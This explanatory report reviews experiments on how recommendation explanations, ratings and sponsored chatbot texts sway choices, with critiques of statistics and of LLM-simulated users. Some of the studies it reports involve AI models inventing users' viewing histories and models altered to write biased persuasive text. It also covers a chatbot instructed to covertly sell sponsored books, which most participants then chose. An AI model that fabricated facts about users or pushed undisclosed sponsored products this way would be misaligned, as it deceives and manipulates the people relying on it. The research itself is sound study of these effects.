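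People's willingness to watch a film, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.53 with no explanation, 4.31 with a generic one and 4.70 with one that mentioned their past films. The drop with the generic explanation is doubtful because it was no longer statistically significant in a model that accounted for each person rating several films and for differences such as age. In the same model, mentioning past films raised willingness by 0.24 points compared with no explanation, about twice the standard error.

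Feng and colleagues also asked people how helpful the recommendation was, and whether the text helped them judge how much they would like the film and decide faster. The combined score hardly differed, at 5.24 with no explanation and 5.27 with either kind of explanation. So the personalised text made people somewhat keener to watch without making them feel much better equipped to choose. Whether they would have chosen well is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that people's views might change after watching.

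Two of the other studies also measured effectiveness by asking people how informed they felt. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) asked 326 participants whether they felt able to make an informed decision. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) compared explanations that mentioned only a film's strengths with ones that also mentioned weaknesses, and asked 129 people whether the information was enough to assess the film. These questions are quick to ask, and someone who feels uninformed probably has good reason to. But someone who has read only about a film's strengths may feel well informed because they don't know what is missing. In the camera experiment, too, the text that left the fewest people without an opinion produced the least accurate opinions.

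The fourth study shows how badly people's impressions can mislead an assessor. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that a model wrote from varying amounts of information. 216 people rated them on six questions, including whether the text convinced them to watch the film. They gave the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, to explanations written when the model had no information about the user's viewing history or how the recommender had chosen the film. That model was instructed to write for a layperson and make the system more transparent. When it lacked information about users, it made up viewing histories or favourite genres for them.

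Explanations based on the actual chain of links from the user to the film had the lowest average rating, 3.12. They were also the shortest, at about one sentence, and longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, so people may have been rewarding detail more than invention. Explanations based on real viewing histories scored 3.49 to 3.57, only slightly below the invented ones. The recommendations came from a public dataset of other people's tastes, so the people rating them were probably less able than real users to spot a false claim about "your" favourite genre.

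## How to isolate the effect of the wording

Suppose a shop's assistant recommends a pair of headphones with a paragraph of praise, and 12% of the people who see it buy them. Some of these buyers would have bought the headphones after just seeing them in a list, and others would have needed only the words "recommended for you", so the paragraph didn't cause all of the sales. An experimenter can separate the effects of the listing, the label and the paragraph by randomly assigning people to different versions of the page. Here is an example with invented numbers.

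| What people see | Share who buy the headphones | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| A page without the headphones | 2%, who search for them | |
| The headphones in a list | 5% | 3 points for exposure |
| The same list, with the label "recommended for you" | 9% | 4 points for endorsement |
| The same list and label, with the paragraph | 12% | 3 points for the argument |

The paragraph added 3 points. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would have credited it with 10.

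Even those 3 points may not all be due to the wording. Any paragraph makes the headphones stand out, so the experimenter also needs a version with a neutral paragraph of about the same length. If 10% of people buy after reading the neutral paragraph, the praise accounts for only 2 of the 3 points.

The measured effect of each step might also depend on the order of the steps. Without the label, readers might take the praise itself as a recommendation, and the paragraph would appear to have a larger effect. An assessor testing a particular text should therefore change only that text and keep the rest of the page as customers see it.

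### Seeing a film and being told to see it

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated exposure from endorsement in a field experiment on MovieLens. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings, sorted them and cut the list into threes. Within each three, they put one film at random into each of these groups:

- Control: the site neither recommended the film nor asked about it.
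- Exposure only: the film could appear in a survey, which showed its title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give it.
- Recommended: the film could appear in the survey and also among the "top picks" on the homepage, next to its predicted rating.

Films next to each other in the list had nearly the same predicted rating, so the three groups should have suited each user about equally well.

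The researchers followed 1,006 users for about six months. In their preferred analysis, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of the recommended ones. Exposure therefore added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation another 1.8. (The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 as the gain over the control group, but its results section describes it as the gain over exposure.) Among films that had been in the survey, the estimated gain from recommendation was 1.2 points.

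MovieLens doesn't stream films, so the researchers had to infer what people watched from their ratings and the viewing dates they gave. When they counted every new rating as a viewing, exposure seemed to add 1.1 points and recommendation 1.3, probably because the survey also prompted people to rate films they had seen long before. The stricter measure is more believable, but the result can depend a lot on what an assessor counts as acceptance.

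The survey was also a weaker exposure than the homepage, where users could click on a top pick to read about it or watch the trailer. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user visited its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while the survey had no effect on visits. Some of the gain from recommendation may therefore come from prominence and convenience rather than from users learning that the site recommended the film.

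Aridor and colleagues think the main reason is that recommendations give users information that changes their expectations. Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. But recommendations hardly changed the measured expectations, which moved only about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction even among the least certain users. At 1 point per star, this accounts for about 0.05 of the 1.8 points, and a slight fall in uncertainty accounts for about the same amount.

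The measured change might be too small because the researchers could ask a second time only about films that people had not watched in the meantime, which left out those whom a recommendation convinced most. Their explanation is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. In a newer version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), they again conclude that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers.

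MovieLens showed its top picks on the homepage with a predicted rating and no written argument, and this more than doubled viewing compared with exposure alone. If a company adds persuasive text to its recommendations and reports that people accept them twice as often as items it doesn't recommend, the text may have had no effect.

### A label on a random item

The films recommended on MovieLens were ones that users had a good chance of enjoying. Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, removed this advantage by recommending items at random. They built two fictitious online shops, one offering 18 backpacks to 164 visitors and the other offering 24 hotels to 239 visitors. About half the visitors saw one item marked as a recommendation, with no reason given.

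Few people chose the recommended item. In the backpack shop 6.7% did, against 5.6% expected by chance, and in the hotel shop 3.8% did, against 4.2%. Only about 80 people saw a recommended backpack, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect, but the label clearly did not persuade most people.

The recommendation did influence which other items people chose. When the recommended backpack was light (1.7 to 2.8 kg), people chose one weighing 2.26 kg on average. When it was heavy (2.9 to 4.0 kg), the average was 2.60 kg. In both shops, the price of the chosen item also rose by about a fifth of any increase in the price of the recommended one. The researchers attribute these effects to anchoring. But the number of stars of the recommended hotel had no visible effect on the number of stars of the hotel people chose.

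An assessor who counts only how many people buy the sponsored item can miss part of the recommendation's effect. An expensive recommended backpack can benefit the shop even if almost nobody buys it, because it can make another backpack look better by comparison. To detect this, the assessor has to record what everyone bought and compare prices and features as well as acceptance rates.

People who saw a recommended backpack also felt somewhat more confident in their choice and found it easier to make, though the effect on confidence was only just significant and neither effect was significant for hotels. The recommendations were random, so they contained no information about which backpack suited each person and gave people no good reason to be more confident. The participants were mostly students and did not buy anything, so the size of these effects in a real shop is uncertain.

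### Changing only the argument

To isolate the effect of the argument, an experimenter has to show people the same items, recommend all of them and vary only what the explanations contain. Google researchers Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) came close to this in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, which reports a two-stage experiment with 129 people in the US.

First, participants went through about 400 films, marked those they had seen and said whether they had liked them. A combination of three standard recommenders then ranked the unseen films for each person. The researchers split this ranking into thirds, and every later task offered one film from each third. These are called the top, middle and lowest films below.

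In the second stage, each participant did 12 of these tasks. They imagined that they were travelling alone and could rent one of the three films for free. Every film had a title, a poster and a synopsis. What else they saw depended on the task:

- In two tasks, there were no explanations.
- In two tasks, each film had a neutral explanation with two good points and two bad points taken from Amazon reviews, such as "suspenseful" and "predictable".
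- In eight tasks, the researchers picked one of the three films at random and changed its mix. They praised it with three or four good points out of four, or criticised it with three or four bad ones. The other two films kept their neutral explanations.

Half of the explanations were lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. For the other half, a language model turned the same kind of points into a sentence or two.

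The table shows how often people chose each film. The "praised" and "criticised" columns combine the milder and stronger versions, as the paper does, so readers cannot tell whether four good points worked better than three.

| Film | All explanations neutral | This film praised | This film criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Lowest | 32% | 38% | 21% |

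Balog and colleagues highlight two of these results, that criticism reduced choices of the top film by 9% and that praise increased choices of the lowest by almost 19%. Both figures are relative changes, not percentage points. The lowest film's share rose from 32% to 38%, a gain of 6 points, or about 19% of 32. The top film's share fell from 40% to 37%. This 3-point drop is 7.5% of 40, so the 9% was presumably calculated from shares before rounding. Reading the 19% as percentage points would make the effect seem three times as large as it was.

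Praise increased the middle film's share of choices by half, or 14 percentage points. This was the largest change from the neutral condition, though the paper doesn't highlight it.

### Which differences could be chance

The paper gives a margin of error for each share but does not test whether praise or criticism changed it. A rough test is possible with the usual formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ choices:

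standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Participants made 258 choices with neutral explanations (129 people, two tasks each). The paper doesn't report how many they made with, for example, the lowest film praised. Each person did four tasks in which one film was praised, and each film had a one-in-three chance of being praised, so the number should be close to 129 × 4 ÷ 3 = 172.

For the lowest film, the standard error of the difference between 38% and 32% is then about 4.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 6-point difference, from −3 to +15 points. The increase the researchers highlight could easily be due to chance, and so could the 3-point drop for the top film.

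| Comparison | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top film: praised against neutral | +9 | −1 to +19 |
| Middle film: praised against neutral | +14 | +5 to +23 |
| Lowest film: praised against neutral | +6 | −3 to +15 |
| Top film: criticised against neutral | −3 | −12 to +6 |
| Middle film: criticised against neutral | +2 | −7 to +11 |
| Lowest film: criticised against neutral | −11 | −19 to −3 |
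| Top film: praised against criticised | +12 | +2 to +22 |
| Middle film: praised against criticised | +12 | +2 to +22 |
| Lowest film: praised against criticised | +17 | +8 to +26 |

With nine comparisons, one or two misleadingly large differences would not be surprising. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.6% here. The only results that meet this stricter threshold are the 14-point rise for the middle film (p ≈ 0.003) and the 17-point gap between praise and criticism for the lowest film (p ≈ 0.0004).

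These calculations assume that every choice is independent, but each person made 12, and someone who ignores explanations in one task probably ignores them in others. The calculations also rely on estimated numbers of choices and on rounded shares. These problems are unlikely to overturn a result as clear as the 17-point gap, but they could change borderline results in either direction. An assessor with the raw data should use a model that accounts for repeated choices by the same person.

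A better test uses the fact that the researchers picked the film to praise at random from the three on offer. If praise made no difference, people would choose that film a third of the time, whatever their tastes and however good the ranking was. Averaged over the three rows of the first table, they chose the praised film 43% of the time and the criticised film 29% of the time. The 10-point gain from praise is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The 4-point loss from criticism is only about two standard errors, so the evidence for it is weaker.

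So the explanations did shift choices, although the paper's two headline figures are weak evidence of this. An assessor can use the same approach without knowing what users like, by picking the item to promote at random and measuring how much more often than chance people choose it.

### Compared with what?

Praise for the lowest film shifted its share of choices by 6 percentage points compared with a neutral explanation, 17 compared with criticism, and 12 compared with no explanation. Without explanations, people chose the top film 43% of the time, the middle one 31% and the lowest 26%. All three shifts are correct, but a company defending its texts would naturally quote the first because it is the smallest.

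Oddly, neutral explanations seem to have helped the lowest-ranked film, which rose from 26% to 32% and overtook the middle one. Balog and colleagues suggest that a mix of good and bad points might encourage people to take a risk on a lower-ranked film. They doubt the result is random noise, given the sample size. But the 6-point rise is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the 4-point lead over the middle film is less than one, so chance seems a good explanation.

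The sensible comparison for a sponsored text is what the assistant would have written without a sponsor, which could be a balanced list of pros and cons or no reasons at all.

### Lists and sentences

The format of the explanations mattered more than the researchers' summary suggests. The gap between praise and criticism averaged 20 points over the three films when the explanations were lists, but only 7 when they were sentences. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). The 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 8, so the sentence half of the experiment doesn't show on its own that bias shifts choices.

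Balog and colleagues think the icons made the good and bad points obvious, while the sentences tended to hide them. This seems right, since four thumbs-up icons beside one film and a mixture beside the others are hard to miss. But this doesn't show that prose is safe, because their sentences were flat and only strung the points together, along the lines of "This movie is said to be suspenseful, but others find it predictable." An assistant instructed to sell would write something livelier and could tailor it to the user.

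The experiment also varied content more than style. The explanation with four good points gave people different information about the film than the neutral one did, and some of it may have been useful. So the 10-point gain measures what a company can achieve by selecting which true, or at least sincere, comments to pass on. It doesn't measure the effect of phrasing the same comments better.

### Oscars, crowds and friends

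Other researchers have compared different kinds of appeal. Gkika and Lekakos (2014), in *The persuasive role of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They wrote five short messages for each principle, and 17 experts picked the one that fitted it best:

- Authority: the film had won three Oscars.
- Social proof: 87% of users in the survey had given it 4 or 5 stars.
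- Liking: the user's Facebook friends liked it.
- Reciprocity: a friend who had once taken the user's advice on a film now recommended this one.
- Scarcity: it would be in cinemas for only about two weeks.
- Commitment: watching it might change the user's mind about this kind of film.

The 148 participants first rated films, including how much they wanted to see ones they hadn't seen. The system then picked a film that each participant had little interest in seeing, and the participant rated it again with each of the six messages. Ratings rose on average. The messages about Oscars and other users' ratings raised them most, and the difference between those two was not significant.

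The rise is weak evidence of persuasion. If a participant gave a film the lowest possible rating, any change must be a rise, and some participants who rated a film low on a whim would have rated it higher the second time without any message. Gkika and Lekakos had no group that rated the film again after a neutral message, so we can't subtract this effect.

The ranking of the messages is more trustworthy, because this problem affects all six equally. But each principle had only one message, and some messages contained much stronger evidence than others. For example, three Oscars are a reason to think a film is good, but the dates of its cinema run aren't. The Oscars message may have ranked first because it appealed to authority or, if people believed it, because it was the most informative. The researchers used the same message whichever film a participant had rated low, so it presumably wasn't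 true of every film. To test the effect of authority itself, they would have needed both a weak and a strong appeal to authority, and likewise for the other principles.

### "People like you" or "similar items"

A company can also recommend the same item and change only how it explains the recommendation. Many recommenders use both the behaviour of similar users and the features of items, so an explanation based on either one can be partly true. In *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, Gai and Klesse compared these two explanations in a series of experiments, including two with a media company that publishes articles on WeChat.

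In the first WeChat experiment, readers who reached the end of an article saw two recommended articles. The line above one said that people who liked the article they had just read also liked the recommended one, and the line above the other offered more analyses of scientific research. The experiment used 31 pairs of articles over 31 days. The article under the first line got clicks from 0.72% of readers, and the article under the second got clicks from 0.51%. That is a relative increase of about 40%, or about 2 extra clicks per 1,000 readers.

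The second experiment, 14 months later, replaced the line about scientific research with "Similar to this article". The click rates were 1.25% and 1.06%, after an adjustment for when the articles first appeared. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant (p = 0.075). Gai and Klesse also left out one article with an extreme click rate from each experiment. When the article left out of the second experiment was included, the advantage in that experiment disappeared.

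These results are fragile because the researchers couldn't randomise readers. They assigned each article to one of the two lines instead, so a few attractive titles under one line could change the result. Despite the thousands of readers, the effective sample was about 30 articles per line.

Their experiment with paintings is more convincing. They randomly assigned 403 people to one of the two lines and let them browse the same 50 paintings. Each time people liked a painting, they could click to see a related one. They did so 46.6% of the time when the button mentioned people who liked the painting, and 43.2% when it offered a similar painting. The gap was about 8 points among people who had never visited an art museum, with no clear gap among frequent visitors. Gai and Klesse suggest that experienced people see their own taste as unusual, so they have less reason to follow others who share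 one of their preferences.

In later experiments with books, the advantage of mentioning other people shrank when the first book was unattractive, and became a disadvantage when people learned that the other customers were unlike them, for example much younger. This fits the idea that people treat the mention of other customers as evidence about their own likely taste, and do not simply follow the crowd. If so, the wording is a problem mainly when it gives people a wrong idea of how the system chose, and researchers can't tell from clicks whether it does.

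### Turning up the persuasion

Language models make it easy to vary an explanation's tone directly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a class. Then 320 people made the same judgments with its help. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

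People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Making the explanation persuasive didn't lead people to follow the prediction more often, and the extreme style seemed to make them follow it less, perhaps because they found that style unconvincing.

Because these questions have right answers, the researchers could also check whether the explanations helped, and they found that accuracy hardly changed. In an unplanned analysis, the extra trust went largely to wrong predictions, so people seemed to become worse at telling good advice from bad. This result needs confirmation, but it would explain why people didn't become more accurate when they followed a mostly correct model more often.

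The task differs from shopping in ways that could weaken persuasion. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right, and the model was wrong in about 3 cases out of 10, which regularly reminded them not to trust it too much. Someone choosing headphones gets no such feedback. The model was also arguing for its own prediction rather than for a sponsor's product. The tests of chatbots that promote products are closer to sponsored recommendations.

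### When people could hear every song

If endorsements and arguments fill gaps in what people know, they should matter less when people can try everything first. Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli tested this in *Songs of a Future Past* with 1,107 people, nearly all of them university students. Participants could spend up to €1.98 of the experimenters' money on a selection of ten 1960s songs, which cost €0.99 each and were unknown to almost all of them. They could listen for as long as they liked, and sessions lasted nearly 17 minutes on average.

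A control group saw the ten songs in a grid, in random order. Each of the other groups saw the same grid with either star ratings, download counts, or a personal recommendation for a second song after they bought the first. None of these additions significantly changed any song's share of downloads. If people had followed the crowd, the popular songs should have increased their lead, but they didn't.

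This is a serious counterexample to the view that ratings and recommendations always steer people. The participants made real choices, unlike in most of the film experiments, and the sample was fairly large. Still, "no influence" is too strong a conclusion. The researchers used a strict threshold because they tested ten songs at once. By a rough calculation, a song with 10% of downloads would have had to gain or lose about 6 percentage points for the change to count as significant, which is as large as the shift from 32% to 38% in the film experiment.

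The stars and download counts were also accurate. They reflected what the control group had bought, so the song with five stars was the one listeners tended to prefer anyway. False ratings might have influenced people more, as they did in the experiments on anchoring, or people might have relied on what they heard and ignored those too.

Another group saw the songs in a scrollable list, with the most popular at the top and only three visible at once. Having to scroll changed every song's share of listening. The top two songs together got 45% of downloads, up to 16% more than in the other groups. Position had some effect even in the grid, which showed all ten songs at once. The first slot there got up to 5% more downloads than other slots.

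Antenore and colleagues conclude that people use mental shortcuts when exploring is tedious and make up their own minds when it is easy. They use this to explain the strong influence of download counts in an earlier experiment with 48 songs. Their explanation is sensible, but they didn't test it directly. In the scrollable list, the most popular songs were also the easiest to reach, so people may have chosen them simply because they heard them first. A direct test would show people honest ratings, false ratings or no ratings, on both a short list and a long one, with the songs in random order.

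## When the users in a study are simulated

The ratings, prices and choices discussed so far came from people, who are slow and expensive to recruit. In the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues, people judged 100 explanations, while language models judged nearly 18,000. Researchers may therefore be tempted to replace people with simulated users, which are LLMs prompted to choose or rate as a person would.

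One of the most alarming figures about persuasive explanations comes from a study with simulated users. *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that biased explanations led close to 50% of these users to change their choice. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, simulated the users based on the purchase histories of real Amazon customers. Ten human volunteers only rated explanations, to help the researchers decide which model should simulate the users.

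### Two tests with a favoured product

The researchers altered four small open models that write explanations for recommended products, making them write more persuasively about one target product. The targets were a shampoo, a doll and a bike, from Amazon's beauty, toys and sports categories. The persuasive texts used three of Cialdini's principles: scarcity, authority and social proof.

In the first test, the simulated users had no established preference. GPT-3.5-turbo ranked explanations for ten products, including the target, by persuasiveness. The target scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Its average score was between 0.22 and 0.32 with the original models, depending on the model and category, and between 0.82 and 0.92 with the altered models.

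Ranking ten products at random would give an average of 0.29, so the original texts gave the target no clear advantage. An average of 0.82 is possible only if the target came first at least 64% of the time. The alteration therefore had a large effect on GPT-3.5-turbo's rankings. But the task was to rank texts by persuasiveness, which is different from choosing what to buy.

The second test added an established preference. The researchers took each customer's purchase history, removed the last item and gave GPT-3.5-turbo the rest. An altered model then wrote explanations for two products, the customer's actual last purchase and the target. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the target in 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the altered model and the product category. The "close to 50%" in the paper's abstract is the top of that range.

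### No rate for ordinary text

If GPT-3.5-turbo had ignored the explanations and chosen at random, it would have picked the target 50% of the time, so a rate of 20% to 50% is not evidence of persuasion on its own. To show that the biased text changed choices, the researchers would have needed to repeat the test with explanations from the original models. They made that comparison in the first test but don't report one for the second.

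The missing number could change the conclusion completely. All three rows of this invented example are compatible with the published range:

| Choose the target after ordinary text | Choose the target after biased text | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | +35 points |
| 38% | 40% | +2 points |
| 50% | 40% | −10 points |

The third row is unlikely, because the altered texts affected the rankings so strongly in the first test. But the paper gives no way to choose between the first two rows.

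Chen, Ma and colleagues describe the simulated users as abandoning their intended items. The real customer bought the last item in the history, but the simulated user never saw that purchase or stated an intention. GPT-3.5-turbo might simply have been bad at predicting what the customer would buy next. Someone with a long history of buying make-up might well pick the shampoo over an obscure hair clip, regardless of the explanations.

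### How well the simulator matched ten volunteers

To choose a simulator, the researchers had six language models and the ten volunteers rate explanations on a three-point scale, and used the volunteers' average ratings as the benchmark. GPT-3.5-turbo came closest, with a macro-precision of 72.95% and a macro-recall of 50.33%.

Precision for the rating "high" is the share of texts the model rated high that the volunteers also rated high. Recall is the share of texts the volunteers rated high that the model also rated high. "Macro" means that the researchers calculated each measure for each of the three ratings and averaged the results.

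Here is an invented example with 30 texts that gives similar scores.

| Volunteers' rating | Model rates low | Model rates medium | Model rates high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10 texts) | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Medium (10 texts) | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| High (10 texts) | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The precision is 100% for low, 39% for medium and 75% for high, which averages to 71%. The recall is 30%, 90% and 30%, which averages to 50%. This model rates 23 of the 30 texts medium and agrees with the volunteers on only half of them all, but its macro-precision is fairly high because it is usually right about the seven texts it rates low or high. GPT-3.5-turbo's errors may have followed a different pattern, but its scores are also consistent with a pattern as bad as this.

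A model that gave every text the same rating would have a macro-recall of 33%, so GPT-3.5-turbo's 50% is about a quarter of the way from there to perfect agreement. The other five models scored between 35% and 45%, but being the best of the six doesn't make GPT-3.5-turbo a good stand-in for people. The volunteers also never chose between products, so even perfect agreement with their ratings would not have shown that the model chooses as people do.

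### The same model as judge and customer

GPT-3.5-turbo also compared the original and altered models' explanations of the target product, and judged the altered ones more persuasive at least 94% of the time. These judgments aren't independent evidence for the result on choices, because if GPT-3.5-turbo is unusually swayed by, say, expert endorsements, that will affect both its judgments and its choices.

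Simulated users' actions can also match their opinions much more closely than real people's do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had language models simulate the participants of a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in answers simulated by GPT-4o mini. A simulated user who is impressed by an explanation may therefore be more likely to act on it than an equally impressed person.

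*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) also provides direct evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo is easier to sway than people are. It tested the model in a game where players choose between baskets of prizes and can pay to see what is inside. In half of the rounds, the game offered one basket as the default. This raised the share of people choosing that basket from 51% to 88%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's share from 33% to 99%. The model almost always chose without looking inside any baskets. These results are a good reason to suspect that the shampoo result is exaggerated, but they don't show by how much, because a default is different from a persuasive paragraph.

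An assessor can't correct the error in simulated users' choices by subtracting a standard amount, because the error varies with the model and the type of influence. When the game suggested another basket after the player had chosen one, people accepted the suggestion 34% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 13%.

### The rewording defence

Chen, Ma and colleagues also tested a defence in which a separate model rewords the request before it reaches the altered explanation model. This reduced the share of simulated users choosing the target by 33% to 68%. These must be relative reductions, since at most about half chose the target without the defence. Telling the explanation model to avoid bias reduced the share by at most 10%, and also telling it to think step by step reduced the share by 13% to 34%.

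The defence worked better than these alternatives on the simulated users, but its value for real people is as uncertain as the original effect. Without knowing how often users choose a product after reading ordinary text, we also can't tell how large the reduction should be. Suppose 20% of users would choose the shampoo after ordinary text and 40% do so after biased text. A 50% reduction would bring the rate back to 20%, but a 68% reduction would lower it to 13%, less than with ordinary text. The researchers trained the rewording model to make explanations less persuasive, so it might also weaken honest explanations of good products, which they didn't test.

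### Newer models and better tests

GPT-3.5-turbo is old, and newer models might imitate people better. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on posts and replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Each model played the person who wrote the post and decided whether a reply had changed its view.

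Half of the replies were successful, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong 41% of the time, and the worst 46%. Some of these errors may come from mislabeled data, since people don't always mark a reply that convinced them. A human stranger might not do much better, and the study didn't test this. But a simulated user has to predict this kind of response to persuasion.

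The models agreed with each other much more than with people, so repeating a simulation with a second model is a weak check. The results also depended heavily on the prompt, which could make people seem either too easy or too hard to persuade. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the person, it wrongly accepted unconvincing replies in 38% of all cases and wrongly rejected convincing ones in 8%. When it only had to predict the person's reaction, those rates were 9% and 38%.

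Simulated customers also seem to lose interest less often than real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) used conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their adult child. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified this message and the real one. Among customers who never paid, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. For example, the model asked how much the service cost at a point where the real parent had written "Busy".

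The gap was especially large after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the offer. Telling the model that it could be uninterested made the simulated non-buyers more realistic, but it made the simulated buyers too resistant. The evidence comes from one service in one language, and a model did the classifying. Still, it suggests that a company testing sales texts on simulated customers would overestimate how well pressure works. The shampoo test had a related problem, as the paper doesn't mention an option to decline both products.

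Adding the missing comparison group might not be enough to show that an explanation changed users' choices. Random assignment works with people because their age, politics and taste exist before the experiment starts. A simulated user has only the traits in its prompt, and the model fills in the rest during the conversation. If an agent praises a slow French drama to a simulated "30-year-old man", the model may continue as a man who loves art films, but as one who prefers thrillers if the agent criticises it. The experimenter is then comparing two men with different tastes, so a difference in their choices may not be due to persuasion.

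Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, tested for this with agents that spoke positively or negatively about a book or film. They then asked the simulated users about things the conversation could not have changed, such as their race, their political party and whether they had already heard of the film. The answers often differed between the positive and negative conversations. Chance would produce some difference, but for many models the difference shrank when the researchers fixed more of the user's traits in advance. Traits related to the topic reduced it most, while general ones such as income and region sometimes increased it. An assessor can add similar questions to any simulated experiment and distrust the result if the answers differ.

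### Screening texts and measuring people

Simulation is most useful when there are too many texts to test on people. Wardatzky and colleagues compared 14 language models with their 216 participants on five types of film explanation. The models and the participants ranked the same type last. The type the models rated highest came fourth with people, but people's ratings for the top four were within about 0.14 points of each other on a five-point scale. The researchers recommend using large models to choose which explanations to test on people, and checking the facts separately, because the models also gave high ratings to explanations with invented viewing histories.

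Simulation can also help compare whole recommenders. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated users with real A/B tests, in which a company shows different customers different versions of its food recommendations. It reports that simulated users give more reliable results when their prompts include a realistic daily context. Comparing the simulation with real tests is the right kind of check, but it supports using the simulation for similar comparisons, not for estimating how many people a new sales text would sway.

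A simulation can predict individual answers well and still misjudge how much a message changes them. In Li and Ji's climate study, the models simulating respondents predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models fitted to real people's answers. But their estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 for the statistical models. The errors were largest for actions. Choosing the prompt that best matched individual answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

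Simulated experiments also tend to find effects too easily. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Some of those effects may be real but too small for the human studies to detect. But if a model produces a significant result about as often whether or not people show the effect, that result is hardly evidence that people would show it.

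Hullman and colleagues therefore consider simulation suitable for exploring ideas and designing studies, but not for confirming a claim about people unless researchers correct the simulated results with human data. Suppose simulated users read 1,000 sponsored texts and shift by 25 points on average. The assessor then tests a random 100 of these texts on people, who shift by 8 points. The simulated users shift by 24 points on the same 100 texts, which is 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 25 − 16 = 9 points.

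This can give a more precise answer than the human test alone, provided that the people tested are representative and that the texts that shift simulated users' choices more also shift people's choices more. If they don't, the simulation adds little, and the assessor has to test more people. Only people can answer some questions, such as whether the headphones were worth the money after a week of use.

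## How to test a chatbot that is told to promote products

A chatbot that sells for a sponsor can change the order of the items, the descriptions and the replies to objections at once. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment that separated some of these influences and that other assessors can copy. The first study, in January 2026, involved 1,209 people in the US who regularly read e-books. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books costing $3 to $10 and picked one, which they expected to receive for free.

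### One book in five

The researchers randomly assigned people to a search page or one of two chatbots. When someone asked a chatbot for, say, war novels, the software found the five closest matches in the catalogue and randomly marked one as sponsored. On the search page, it marked two books in every ten. No publisher paid for this, and participants did not know that any book was sponsored.

| Condition | What people saw | People | Chose a sponsored book |
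|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A page of search results with the sponsored books at the top | 402 | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | A chatbot that showed the sponsored book first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 403 | 26.8% |
| Chat persuasion | The same chatbot and order, but the model wrote the descriptions and had instructions to sell the sponsored book | 404 | 61.2% |

The benchmark here is chance, as it was for the films that Balog and colleagues praised at random. If sponsorship had made no difference, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. This comparison could mislead in a real shop, because companies may pay to promote their best products, which many customers would have bought anyway.

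The persuasion group chose sponsored books 41 points more often than the 20% baseline. But the sponsored book also came first in the row, and people tend to favour whatever comes first. In the chat-placement group, the sponsored book was first too, but the researchers told the model to ignore which book was sponsored. This group chose sponsored books about 7 points more often than the baseline, so the other 34.4 points came from the chatbot's persuasion.

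The paper's abstract instead compares the persuasion group with the search page, and reports that persuasion nearly tripled the rate. Those two groups differ in both interface and sales effort. The choice of comparison matters little here, because the two placement groups were only 4.4 points apart, which could be chance. But an assessor who tested only the search page and the persuasion chatbot would not know how much of the difference came from the interface.

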